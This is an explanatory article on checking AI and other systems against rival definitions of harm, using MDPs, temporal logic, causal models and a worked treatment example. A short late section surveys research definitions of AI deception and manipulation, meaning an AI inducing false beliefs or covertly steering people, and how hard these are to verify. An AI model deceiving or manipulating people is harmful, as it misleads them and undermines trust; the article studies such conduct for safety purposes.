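# Checking and monitoring AI systems against several competing definitions of harm

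## What does it mean to check a system against several definitions of harm?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematics to establish whether a system meets a requirement. An engineer supplies a model of the system and a precise statement of the requirement, and an algorithm determines whether the model satisfies it. The method suits requirements whose meaning nobody disputes, such as that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. But the meaning of "do no harm" is disputed. Philosophers have rival accounts of what harm is, and people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether anyone was harmed. Anyone checking a system for harmfulness must therefore either pick one account or check against several, which may give conflicting answers.

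*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example from autonomous driving. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. It could alert its driver, Bob, who would then have ten seconds to react, but the collision is only eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. He is worse off than he was before the crash, but his injuries would have been much worse if the car had done nothing. He also insists that he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. The dispute over whether the car harmed him is mostly about which of these alternatives to compare his injury with, and more sensor data would not settle it.

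### Models, policies and specifications

Probabilistic model checking is the relevant kind of verification for systems whose behaviour involves chance. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) trace it to the 1980s, when computer scientists wanted to show that randomised algorithms were correct. Engineers have since applied it to airbags, pacemakers, wireless protocols and robots.

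Checking a system starts with a model of it. A state is a snapshot of the system at one moment, and an action is something a decision-maker can do in that state. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model made up of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can head east or southeast. If it heads east, it reaches the next square with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The MDP represents the controller's choice of direction separately from the chance that the robot fails to move.

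A policy, also called a strategy, an adversary or a scheduler, is a rule for choosing actions. It may use memory, so that the choice depends on what has happened so far, and it may randomise. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and every event has a definite probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a cooperative children's game in which the players must collect all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. A die decides nearly everything, and the players have a choice only when it shows a basket, which lets them take whichever fruit they like. A policy for this game is therefore a rule for which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. Even so, the full game has around 22,500 states. Storm, the program the tutorial introduces, can compute the best policy and the probability of winning with it.

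The requirement is written as a specification, which is a precise statement, usually in temporal logic, that each run of the system either satisfies or violates. A run is one complete, usually infinite, history of the system. Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. "Always a", written G a, is true of a run if every state in it has the label a. "Eventually a", written F a, is true if at least one state does. Each operator can be defined using the other, because a run is always free of hazards exactly when it does not eventually reach one. The operators can also be nested. For example, G (request → F answer) means that every request is eventually followed by an answer.

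P(σ, φ) is the probability that a run satisfies the specification φ under the policy σ. Verifying φ at a threshold p means showing that P(σ, φ) ≥ p for every policy σ. An engineer wants this when she doesn't control the choices, for example because they represent an attacker's moves. Synthesising a policy means finding a single σ for which P(σ, φ) ≥ p, or the σ that maximises P(σ, φ). For the robot, one can verify that it reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8 whatever its controller does, or look for the controller that gives it the best chance of reaching the goal without entering a hazardous square. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues see a clear shift towards synthesis in recent years, especially in robotics.

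Verification and synthesis both happen before the system runs. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a single run as it happens and reports whether it meets the specification. It can work without a model of the system, but it observes only the part of the run that has already happened, and often only some of that. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore gives a monitor three possible verdicts: "true" if every run compatible with the observations satisfies the specification, "false" if none does, and "?" otherwise. For example, if the specification is that no error ever occurs, the monitor outputs "?" while there has been no error but one remains possible, and switches permanently to "false" at the first error. Some specifications may never get a "true" or "false" verdict. If a robot must return to its charger infinitely often, a finite period of observation may not settle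 whether it meets that requirement.

### Three accounts of harm

A harm definition is a specification that encodes an account of harm. A run violates it when someone suffered harm according to that account. Much of the philosophical debate concerns three accounts, which all start from well-being, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person.

On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this in terms of possible worlds: an event is harmful overall for a person exactly when she is better off in the world most similar to ours where the event does not occur. Suppose a thief steals the medicine a sick woman needs to survive while a friend is bringing it to her. The thief did not make her ill, but he harmed her because she would have lived if he had not stolen it.

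The counterfactual account has trouble with preemption, where one bad event prevents another. *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, by Johansson and Risberg, describes a case in which the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the actual spraying, so the account implies that it did him no harm, which is hard to believe. Hanna answers that an event can harm a person in some respect, which is called pro tanto harm, without harming her overall. Johansson and Risberg reply that this distinction does not solve the tear gas case, because Batman would not have been better off in any respect without the actual spraying. A defender can devise a special notion of pro tanto harm to cover the case, but that notion would not follow from the counterfactual account itself.

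Omissions raise the opposite problem, because they can count as harm when there seems to be none. Suppose Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, and the Joker talks him into keeping them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, which seems to imply that Batman harmed him. The philosopher Ben Bradley, who devised the case, objects that merely failing to benefit someone is not harming him. Hanna accepts that Batman did harm Robin, if only a little. The argument is that the Joker surely harmed Robin, and did so solely by changing Batman's mind. Since the change of mind had the same effect on Robin, it harmed him too. Anyone who finds this excessive can set a minimum size below which a loss does not count as harm. That would exclude the golf clubs, but not a large sum of money that Batman meant to give away and then kept, and Hanna is content to call that change of mind a harm. Whether this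 is acceptable depends on how much moral weight one wants the word "harm" to carry.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, tries to meet both objections by letting the comparison vary with context. More recent critics argue that the comparison often has no definite answer. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes are chancy, the standard approach to counterfactuals implies that the value of any event for a person ranges from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, looks beyond the usual puzzle cases and argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off.

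On the temporal account, someone suffers harm if she is worse off than she was before. If Al breaks Tim's nose, Tim suffers harm because his nose was intact a moment ago, whether or not somebody else would have broken it had Al stayed at home. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, takes this as a reason to prefer the temporal account to the counterfactual one. She also distinguishes suffering harm from being harmed by someone. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline, but the patient still ends up worse off than she was. The temporal account seems to imply that the doctor harmed her, but on Unruh's reading it implies only that she suffers harm, which is true, and leaves open whether the doctor harmed her.

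Cases in which someone's well-being stays the same are harder for the temporal account to explain. Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is no worse off afterwards than he was just before, yet she has plainly harmed him. Unruh can answer that the boy is worse off than before he fell ill, but she concedes that this answer doesn't work for a patient born with a painful condition, who has never been better off.

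That patient is the natural example for the non-comparative account, on which someone suffers harm if she is in a bad state, whatever came before and whatever would have happened otherwise. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, suggests on the account's behalf that a bad state could be defined by listing the components of a person's well-being, setting an acceptable minimum for each, and counting any state below a minimum as bad. The standard objection is that people can lose a great deal without falling below a minimum. A brain injury that leaves a genius with average intelligence harms her, even though she is not badly off. Seana Shiffrin, a leading defender of the non-comparative view, is willing to say that a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars has suffered no harm, but it is harder to say the same of the genius.

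Rabenberg's second objection concerns improvements. Suppose someone has lost an arm, and a clumsy magician gives her a new one that hurts when she raises it. The magician has caused her to have a bad arm, but it would be odd to say that he harmed her.

### Is the concept of harm worth keeping?

In a 2012 passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Bradley responds to these problems by calling the concept of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommending that we replace it with better-behaved notions. His main reason is that the counterfactual account faces counterexamples that look fatal, and no alternative has won much support. He adds that moral disapproval distorts our judgements, since we are readier to call an act harmful when we think it wrong.

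Johansson and Risberg argue that the failure of existing accounts does not show that harm is a collection of unrelated things, and that some of the failures suggest the opposite. The counterfactual account fails in the golf clubs case because it implies too much harm, and adding further conditions under which something counts as harm would only imply more. If moralising distorts our judgements, defenders of a unified theory may discount the judgements that conflict with it. Johansson and Risberg propose that to harm someone is to affect her well-being adversely, and they do not analyse "affect adversely" further. The tear gas affects Batman adversely, but it is less clear whether Batman's keeping the clubs adversely affects anyone. They regard it as a merit of the proposal that unclear cases stay unclear. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) resumes the dispute with Bradley.

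The reply is good philosophy, but a model checker can't use it. The algorithm has to decide whether each run contains harm, and "affects adversely" leaves that decision to human judgement. Bradley's advice is more useful here. "Below the outcome without treatment", "below the starting level" and "below a fixed minimum" are well-defined, so a program can check a model against each of them, whether or not any deserves to be called harm. Beckers and colleagues more ambitiously propose a formal causal definition of harm that compares the outcome with a default level of utility, and they treat many disagreements about harm as disagreements about the default.

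### The treatment example

A simple medical decision shows how much the three definitions can differ. A patient starts at a well-being of 5. Without treatment, half of patients (type A) will fall to 2 and the other half (type B) will rise to 8. The doctor cannot tell which type a patient is. She can wait, give a drug, or operate. The drug brings type A patients to 4 and type B patients to 6. Surgery brings a patient of either type to 6 with probability 0.8 and to 0 with probability 0.2.

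As an MDP, the doctor's decision has one initial state with three actions, and chance determines which end state follows. Waiting can lead to two end states, the drug to two and surgery to four. Each end state records the patient's type and final well-being, and the system stays there forever. The patient's type is drawn after the doctor chooses, so no policy can use it.

Each harm definition has the form "always not below some level". For the counterfactual definition, the level is this patient's untreated outcome, which is 2 or 8 depending on type. It is 5 for the temporal definition and 3 for the non-comparative one. These levels are stipulated, and choosing them means taking a position on disputed questions. Fixing the untreated outcome by type removes the indeterminacy that troubles Wingårdh, but it also decides what counts as the alternative to treatment. If the doctor had been about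 to give the drug but changed her mind, a type A patient would end at 2 instead of 4, and on Hanna's version of the counterfactual account the doctor's change of mind would harm him. With the untreated outcome as the baseline, waiting can never count as harm under the counterfactual definition. It can still do badly on the other two, because the definitions concern harm the patient suffers, whoever or whatever causes it.

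If the patients wait, they all get their untreated outcome, so the probability of no counterfactual harm is 1. Type A patients end at 2, which is below both the temporal baseline of 5 and the non-comparative threshold of 3, so the probabilities of no temporal harm and no non-comparative harm are 0.5 each. With the drug, type A patients end above their untreated 2 and type B patients end below their untreated 8, so the probability of no counterfactual harm is 0.5. The probability of no temporal harm is also 0.5, but type B patients are now the ones who avoid harm, because they end above 5 and type A patients end below it. No patient ends below 3, so the probability of no non-comparative harm is 1.

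Successful surgery leaves a type A patient better off than no treatment would, but it leaves a type B patient worse off, at 6 instead of 8. Failed surgery leaves either type worse off. Surgery therefore avoids counterfactual harm only when it succeeds on a type A patient, which has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Patients of either type end up above both 5 and 3 if surgery succeeds and above neither if it fails, so the remaining entries are both 0.8.

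| Action | No counterfactual harm (not below untreated outcome) | No temporal harm (not below 5) | No non-comparative harm (not below 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drug | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Surgery | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Waiting is best under the counterfactual definition, surgery under the temporal one, and the drug under the non-comparative one. Average well-being is nearly the same for all three actions, at 5 for waiting and the drug and 4.8 for surgery. Some of these results depend on the exact numbers chosen. If the non-comparative minimum were 4.5 instead of 3, type A patients on the drug would fall below it, and the drug's perfect score would drop to 0.5.

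Verifying a system against several definitions is straightforward because each definition can be checked separately. "Every policy meets every specification" means the same as "for each specification, every policy meets it". Three checks therefore establish that, whatever the doctor does, the probability of avoiding harm is at least 0.4 on the counterfactual definition and at least 0.5 on each of the others. Synthesis cannot be split up in this way, because the best policy is different for each definition. The best policies for each definition alone achieve probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 1, but no single policy, even a randomised one, achieves all three. To avoid counterfactual harm with certainty, the doctor must always wait, which gives a probability of only 0.5 on each of the other two definitions. Pareto curves can show which combinations are achievable, and a doctor unsure which definition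 is right might also weight each by her confidence in it.

A monitor may reach a verdict under one definition of harm but never under another. Suppose the doctor operates, the patient ends at 6, and nobody learns his type. The temporal and non-comparative verdicts are both "true". The counterfactual verdict is "?" however long the monitor watches, because without the operation a type A patient would have ended at 2 and a type B patient at 8. If the operation had failed, the verdict would have been "false" on all three definitions, because 0 is below both 2 and 8. With the drug, the monitor can tell the patient's type from the outcome, because only type A patients end at 4.

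## Can rival definitions of harm be written in a form a model checker accepts?

A model checker can use a harm definition only if each run of the model definitely satisfies or violates it. The non-comparative and temporal definitions meet this condition once every state records the person's well-being, w. In the treatment example, they are G (w ≥ 3) and G (w ≥ 5) respectively. If patients started at different levels, the modeller could copy each starting level into a variable w₀ that never changes, and check G (w ≥ w₀). To compare each moment with the one before it, the modeller can store the previous level instead. With ten levels of well-being, storing one extra value makes the model at most ten times larger.

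Counterfactual harm is harder to express for a model checker because it depends on a run that did not happen. The treatment example avoided this problem because each end state recorded the patient's type, which determined what would have happened without treatment, but most models contain no such record.

### Why an MDP does not settle counterfactual harm

Consider a simpler model with two actions, waiting and a drug. After either one, the patient recovers with probability 0.5 and dies with probability 0.5. Let q be the probability that the drug ruins a patient, meaning that he would recover if he waited but dies if he takes it. Patients then fall into four groups:

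| | Recovers with the drug | Dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers if he waits | 0.5 − q | q |
| Dies if he waits | q | 0.5 − q |

Every row and column adds up to 0.5, as the MDP requires, for any q from 0 to 0.5. At q = 0 the drug makes no difference to anybody, while at q = 0.5 it saves half of all patients and kills the other half. An algorithm whose only input is the MDP must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot compute the probability of counterfactual harm. Even a larger trial would find 50% recovery in both arms whatever q is, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

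The MDP does imply bounds on the fraction of patients a treatment harms, meaning those who would have recovered only without it. If a fraction p₀ of patients recovers without the treatment and p₁ recovers with it, the fraction harmed lies between max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁). For a treatment that raises recovery from 0.5 to 0.8, the range is 0 to 0.2. These bounds are enough to show that the treatment meets a limit of 0.2, but not whether it meets a limit of 0.05.

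To get a single number, the modeller has to add a coupling, which is a rule for how the outcomes of different actions are related in the same person. In the treatment example, the patient's type plays this role. If the end states recorded only well-being, the model would not connect the outcomes of waiting (2 or 8) with those of surgery (6 or 0). Surgery would then avoid counterfactual harm with probability 0.3 if every failed operation fell on a patient who would otherwise have dropped to 2, and 0.5 if every failure fell on a patient who would have risen to 8. The figure of 0.4 comes from assuming that surgery fails equally often for both types. The drug's figure of 0.5 holds under any coupling, because both of its outcomes, 4 and 6, lie between 2 and 8, so it helps everyone who would have dropped and hurts everyone who would have risen.

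### Two causal definitions of harm

A structural causal model is a standard way to write down a coupling. Its background variables contain all the randomness, and every other variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and the background variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged. The values of the background variables therefore determine the same person's outcome under every action.

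In the treatment example, the background variables are the patient's type and whether an operation on him would succeed. Suppose the doctor has operated and the patient is at 6. To work out what would have happened if she had waited, one first updates the background variables on the evidence. The operation succeeded, but success is equally likely for both types, so each type still has probability 0.5. Replacing surgery with waiting then gives a result of 2 or 8 with equal probability. A monitor that could only report "?" for this patient can now report a probability of 0.5 that the operation left him worse off.

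Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use such models to make the counterfactual account quantitative. Their definition takes a utility function U and a default action, such as giving a placebo. If action a led to outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have had, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability of each, given what actually happened. Only cases in which the person would have been better off add to the harm. Benefit is the mirror image, and expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

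With waiting as the default, the drug in the treatment example has an expected benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 1, because it gives every type A patient two points and takes two from every type B patient. Average well-being is the same as with waiting, so a doctor who considered only averages would be indifferent. Richens and colleagues propose maximising expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ measures aversion to harm. For any positive λ, the doctor would wait. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no objective that depends only on actions and their outcomes can reliably replace this one. For any such objective, some change in how outcomes come about will make it favour an action that does needless harm, meaning that another action offers at least as much expected utility with less harm.

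The demonstration on real data uses a dose-response model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, fitted to clinical trials. In this model, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and reduced the effect by only 2%. These numbers assume that the same random noise affects a patient at every dose, a coupling that the trials cannot test.

Beckers and colleagues start from a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if her utility is below the default and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. They use co-author Joseph Halpern's definition of causation, which lets one hold some facts of the actual case fixed while imagining the alternative. This handles preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a lethal cannonball hits him. A simple counterfactual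 test finds no harm, because without the heart attack the cannonball would have killed him. But if one removes the heart attack while holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

They reserve the term "strict harm" for cases in which the alternative would not have been even worse. This distinction clarifies the dispute about the self-driving car that steered into a fence. If the default is an uninjured Bob, the car harmed him, but whether the harm was strict depends on which actions the modeller lists. If the car could only steer or do nothing, the harm was not strict, because doing nothing would have injured Bob more. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict.

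### A case on which they disagree

Richens and colleagues motivate their definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. The causal model has three independent background variables, for robustness, resistance and allergy. Half of patients are robust and recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

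If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, since anyone who dies on it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms patients who are both allergic and robust, who make up 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all patients.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes being cured as the default utility and compares each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 1 fails for the 20% of patients who are neither robust nor responsive to it. Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of them, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including those the disease would have killed, for the same reason that the heart attack harmed Batman. The same reasoning implies that leaving patients untreated harms 46% of them. Half of untreated patients die, and one treatment or the other would have saved all but the 8% of that half who are both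 resistant and allergic.

| | Recovery rate | Harm, with no treatment as default action | Harm, with cure as default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Both definitions favour Treatment 1 over Treatment 2, but they disagree completely about doing nothing. Beckers and colleagues find the zero in the top row unacceptable because it implies that a doctor who wants to minimise harm should prefer no treatment to Treatment 2. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule Richens and colleagues use does not consider harm alone. It gives Treatment 2 a score of 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment a score of 0.5, so doing nothing scores higher only if λ is above 3.

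A second objection concerns a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline for comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug itself did should compare it with no drug. That is a fair answer, but it lets whoever picks the baseline decide the verdict. Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint about their rivals, who handle preemption by counting only the effects that travel along selected causal paths. Without a rule for selecting those paths, modellers can tailor the result.

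Richens and colleagues argue in turn that the rival definition counts harmless actions as harmful. No patient does worse on Treatment 1 than without it, so in medicine it would count as less beneficial for some patients, not harmful to them. They also describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. The soldier dies either way, because one enemy sharpshooter will shoot him if the officer attempts a rescue and another will if he doesn't. Yet under the rival definition, one can hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. The soldier would then survive a rescue, so the officer's decision counts as harming him. Holding such facts fixed gives the right answer in the Batman case but seems to give the wrong one here.

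The two definitions also differ in what each state of the model must record. With a default action, it is one extra fact, the outcome that action would have had. With a default utility, it is the outcome every action would have had. In the treatment example with a default utility of 5, a type A patient on the drug ends at 4, and the drug harmed him only if an operation would have succeeded. No run on the drug shows whether it would have, so the modeller must draw the operation's outcome at random and store it. The probabilities of no harm with this default are 0.5 for waiting, 0.6 for the drug and 0.8 for surgery. Computation is harder too. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm in their sense is DP-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably takes time exponential in the number of variables. They expect practical models to be small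 enough for this not to matter.

### Degrees of harm, uncertainty and several people

*Quantifying Harm* defines the harm of an action relative to an alternative as max(0, min(d, u′) − u), where u is the person's actual utility, u′ is their utility under the alternative and d is the default. The action's harm is the largest such value among the alternatives that pass the causal test. Suppose the default is 5 and a type A patient is left untreated, with a utility of 2. If surgery would have brought him to 6, the harm is 3, because losses above the default do not count. If surgery would have failed, the best alternative is the drug, which would have brought him to 4, so the harm is 2.

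When outcomes are uncertain, the obvious step is to use expected harm, but the choice of default utility can then reverse a decision. Suppose a medicine guarantees a utility of 0.5, while surgery gives 1 but has a small probability p of killing the patient (utility 0). If the default is 1, the medicine does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. For a patient who has long been used to the medicine, 0.5 may be a more natural default. The medicine then does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the lower default favours staying on the medicine.

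Beckers and colleagues doubt that expected harm always matches what people want. Driving at 80% of the speed limit would halve the risk of a fatal accident, so it minimises expected harm if the penalty for death is large enough. Most people still prefer to drive at the limit. The paper allows a weighting function that shrinks or inflates probabilities before expected harm is calculated. This may describe people well, but it is risky as a rule for a verifier. The function applies to each setting of the background variables separately, so the result depends on how finely the modeller divides them. If the function treats one in a million as zero, a one-in-a-thousand risk also counts as zero once somebody splits it into a thousand equally likely cases.

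The simplest way to measure harm to several people is to add up the harm to each. The total depends on each person's default. If everyone's default is their present state of health, killing a passer-by for his organs harms him, but letting five patients go without transplants harms nobody. A sum ignores how harm is distributed, so Beckers and colleagues add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the population's average by a set margin. Someone has to list the protected groups in advance and choose the penalty and the margin.

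### Counterfactual questions about an MDP

In *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemi and Paoletti (2022) added counterfactuals to the specification language. Ordinary probabilistic temporal logic has an operator P≥p(φ), which is true if φ holds with probability at least p. Their logic, PCFTL, puts an intervention before this operator, as in I@t. P≥p(φ). To evaluate this formula, one goes back t steps in an observed run, switches to another policy and computes the probability of φ from there, reusing the observed run's randomness up to the point where that run ends. If t is 0, the formula is a forecast of what would happen if the policy changed now.

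Holding chance fixed while changing the action requires a coupling, a rule that links the outcomes of different actions. Kazemi and Paoletti acknowledge that an MDP does not determine a unique coupling, and they adopt the Gumbel-max model by convention. Each possible next state gets its own random number from a fixed distribution, and the system moves to the state with the largest sum of random number and log probability. This reproduces the MDP's probabilities exactly. The checker keeps the random values consistent with the observed step and reuses them for the other action. The outcome can therefore change only if the other action makes a different outcome more likely relative to the observed one.

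In the model with two actions, this convention makes q depend on how the states are labelled. Waiting and the drug give recovery the same probability, so everyone who died on the drug would also have died waiting, and q is 0. If the modeller instead gives each action its own end states, such as "recovered after waiting" and "recovered after the drug", the actions use separate random numbers, their outcomes become independent, and q is 0.25, even though the probabilities in the MDP are the same. PCFTL's answers are therefore only as credible as the coupling. In the treatment example, the modeller can get the right coupling by drawing the patient's type in a first step, before the doctor acts, and considering only policies that ignore the type. Going back to the doctor's decision then leaves the type unchanged.

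Kazemi and Paoletti check formulas by sampling, with a bounded chance of error, and only over finite time horizons. In their tests on small grid worlds, no check needed more than 125 samples. Their procedure does not cover counterfactual operators nested inside other probabilities. This is a limitation here because "the probability that a run ends in counterfactual harm" has that form. One can still estimate this probability by sampling many runs, evaluating the counterfactual for each, and averaging the results.

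### Properties that relate several runs

A specification applies to one run at a time, whereas a hyperproperty relates several runs. A classic example from security requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, so that an observer learns nothing about the secret inputs. Counterfactual harm looks similar, since it compares a patient's actual run with one in which he waits.

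For models without probabilities, Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, used this resemblance to develop an algorithm. They follow the philosopher David Lewis, for whom "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, if B holds in the closest possible worlds where A does. Their worlds are infinite runs, and one run can count as closer to the actual run than another if it changes only some of what the other changes. There may be no closest run. For example, if a nurse never checks on a patient, we can ask what would have happened had she checked infinitely often. Removing one check from any such run gives a closer run that still has infinitely many. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic handles such cases, and they prove that an algorithm can decide whether a given run satisfies its formulas. The algorithm translates the question into one about hyperproperties.

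Checking is harder when the properties involve probabilities, and model checking is undecidable for the general logics of probabilistic hyperproperties on MDPs. In *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) therefore look for a useful class of these properties that algorithms can handle. The properties they study compare weighted sums of probabilities, possibly under different policies or from different starting states. Each probability must concern a simple event, such as reaching a set of states or visiting it infinitely often. One example is an old method for getting a fair result from a biased coin: toss twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the bias can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, their algorithm shows that the two results need not be equally likely, but that their probabilities never differ by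 more than 0.1. The running time is exponential only in the number of different target sets, and polynomial in many common cases.

The method is fast because, once the policies are fixed, it can compute each probability separately on the original MDP, but this also prevents it from detecting counterfactual harm. It can decide whether death is more likely with the drug than with waiting, but in the model with two actions the answer is "no" for every q. Gerlach and colleagues' method cannot decide properties that follow two runs in parallel, step by step. A logic that includes such properties would not help either if it ran the two copies independently, because that amounts to assuming that q is 0.25. Comparing rates is still useful when the starting state includes the patient's type, because one can then compare two policies separately for type A and type B patients.

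### Deception and manipulation

Deception and manipulation affect what people believe and how they choose, so a model that records only well-being cannot represent them. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires a model of the listener's beliefs but does not assume that the AI system has beliefs. Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, give a stricter definition, in which the deceiver must intentionally cause a false belief that it does not hold. They infer an agent's beliefs and intentions from how it would behave in different circumstances.

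Covertness matters mainly for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) also treats hidden influence as the core of manipulation. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) does not require covertness. Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, which people can do openly, for example by making someone feel guilty.

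Each ingredient makes the model harder to build or check. Suppose a doctor tells her patient that surgery succeeds 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, and he agrees to it. If the state includes his beliefs, "he never has a false belief about the success rate" is an ordinary specification. But the modeller needs a rule for how the patient forms beliefs, and the model grows quickly as beliefs are added. Ten statements that he may believe, disbelieve or leave open give 59,049 combinations.

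This specification treats a doctor who misread a leaflet the same as one who lied. To tell them apart, the model must include the doctor's beliefs, and her policy may use only what she has observed. This makes the MDP partially observable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that, without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every such model whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Verification remains possible with a fixed time limit, or for policies with a fixed amount of memory.

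A single run does not show intention. Two doctors may both know the true figure and both say 95%, one to get the patient's consent and the other out of habit. Ward and colleagues test, roughly, whether a different policy would have served the doctor just as well if the patient had been going to believe the figure anyway. Applying this test requires knowing the doctor's goal and solving a second optimisation problem in an altered model. Checking for covertness also requires the state to record whether the patient realises that the doctor is trying to influence him, and the modeller has to decide what would make him notice.

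## Should an outcome count as harm if any definition says so, if most do, or only if all do?

Once each definition of harm is written as a specification, the simplest way to deal with several is to combine them logically into one, which an ordinary model checker can handle. Someone still has to decide how many of the original specifications a run must violate to count as harmful. The "any" rule requires at least one, "most" requires more than half, and "all" requires every one.

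Let φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ be the counterfactual, temporal and non-comparative definitions. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", a run is free of harm if it satisfies

- φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ φ₃ under "any";
- (φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (φ₁ ∧ φ₃) ∨ (φ₂ ∧ φ₃) under "most";
- φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ∨ φ₃ under "all".

In the treatment example, waiting violates the temporal and non-comparative definitions for type A patients and none for type B. The drug violates exactly one definition for every patient: the temporal one for type A and the counterfactual one for type B. A failed operation violates all three, and a successful one violates only the counterfactual definition, for type B patients. The chances of harm are therefore:

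| Action | Harm under "any" | Harm under "most" | Harm under "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drug | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgery | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The drug is the worst action under "any" and the best under "most". Each row adds up to 1 because the sum is the average number of definitions that a run violates, which happens to be 1 for all three actions. So an action that does better than another under one rule must do worse under a different one.

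### What a proof under each rule guarantees

If a verifier proves that the chance of harm under the "any" rule is at most 0.01, then the chance is at most 0.01 under each listed definition. People who disagree about what counts as harm can rely on this proof without settling their dispute, as long as each person accepts at least one definition on the list.

A proof of safety under "all" is much weaker than one under "any". *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, a 2014 paper on planning with a limited chance of failure, uses the fact that a system meets "one condition or another" with high probability whenever it meets a single one of them with high probability. A developer could therefore pass the test by satisfying the easiest definition and ignoring the rest. Waiting passes this way by satisfying the counterfactual definition alone. But the "all" rule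 is useful for showing that a system is harmful. Surgery has a 0.2 chance of harm under "all", so anyone who accepts one of the three definitions must agree that it harms at least a fifth of patients. The chance under "any" is 0.6, so the true figure lies between 0.2 and 0.6 whichever definition is right.

It is harder to say who benefits from a proof under "most". The drug's chance of harm under this rule is 0, yet a patient who accepts the temporal definition still faces a 0.5 chance of harm. An action could even cause harm by one definition on every run and still have a 0 chance of harm under "most". The result also depends on how finely someone divides the list of definitions. Adding two near-copies of the temporal definition, with levels of 4.8 and 4.9, brings the total to five, so three make a majority. The drug's chance of harm under "most" then rises from 0 to 0.5, and surgery, still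 at 0.2, becomes the best action. In this example, such copies don't change the results under "any" or "all".

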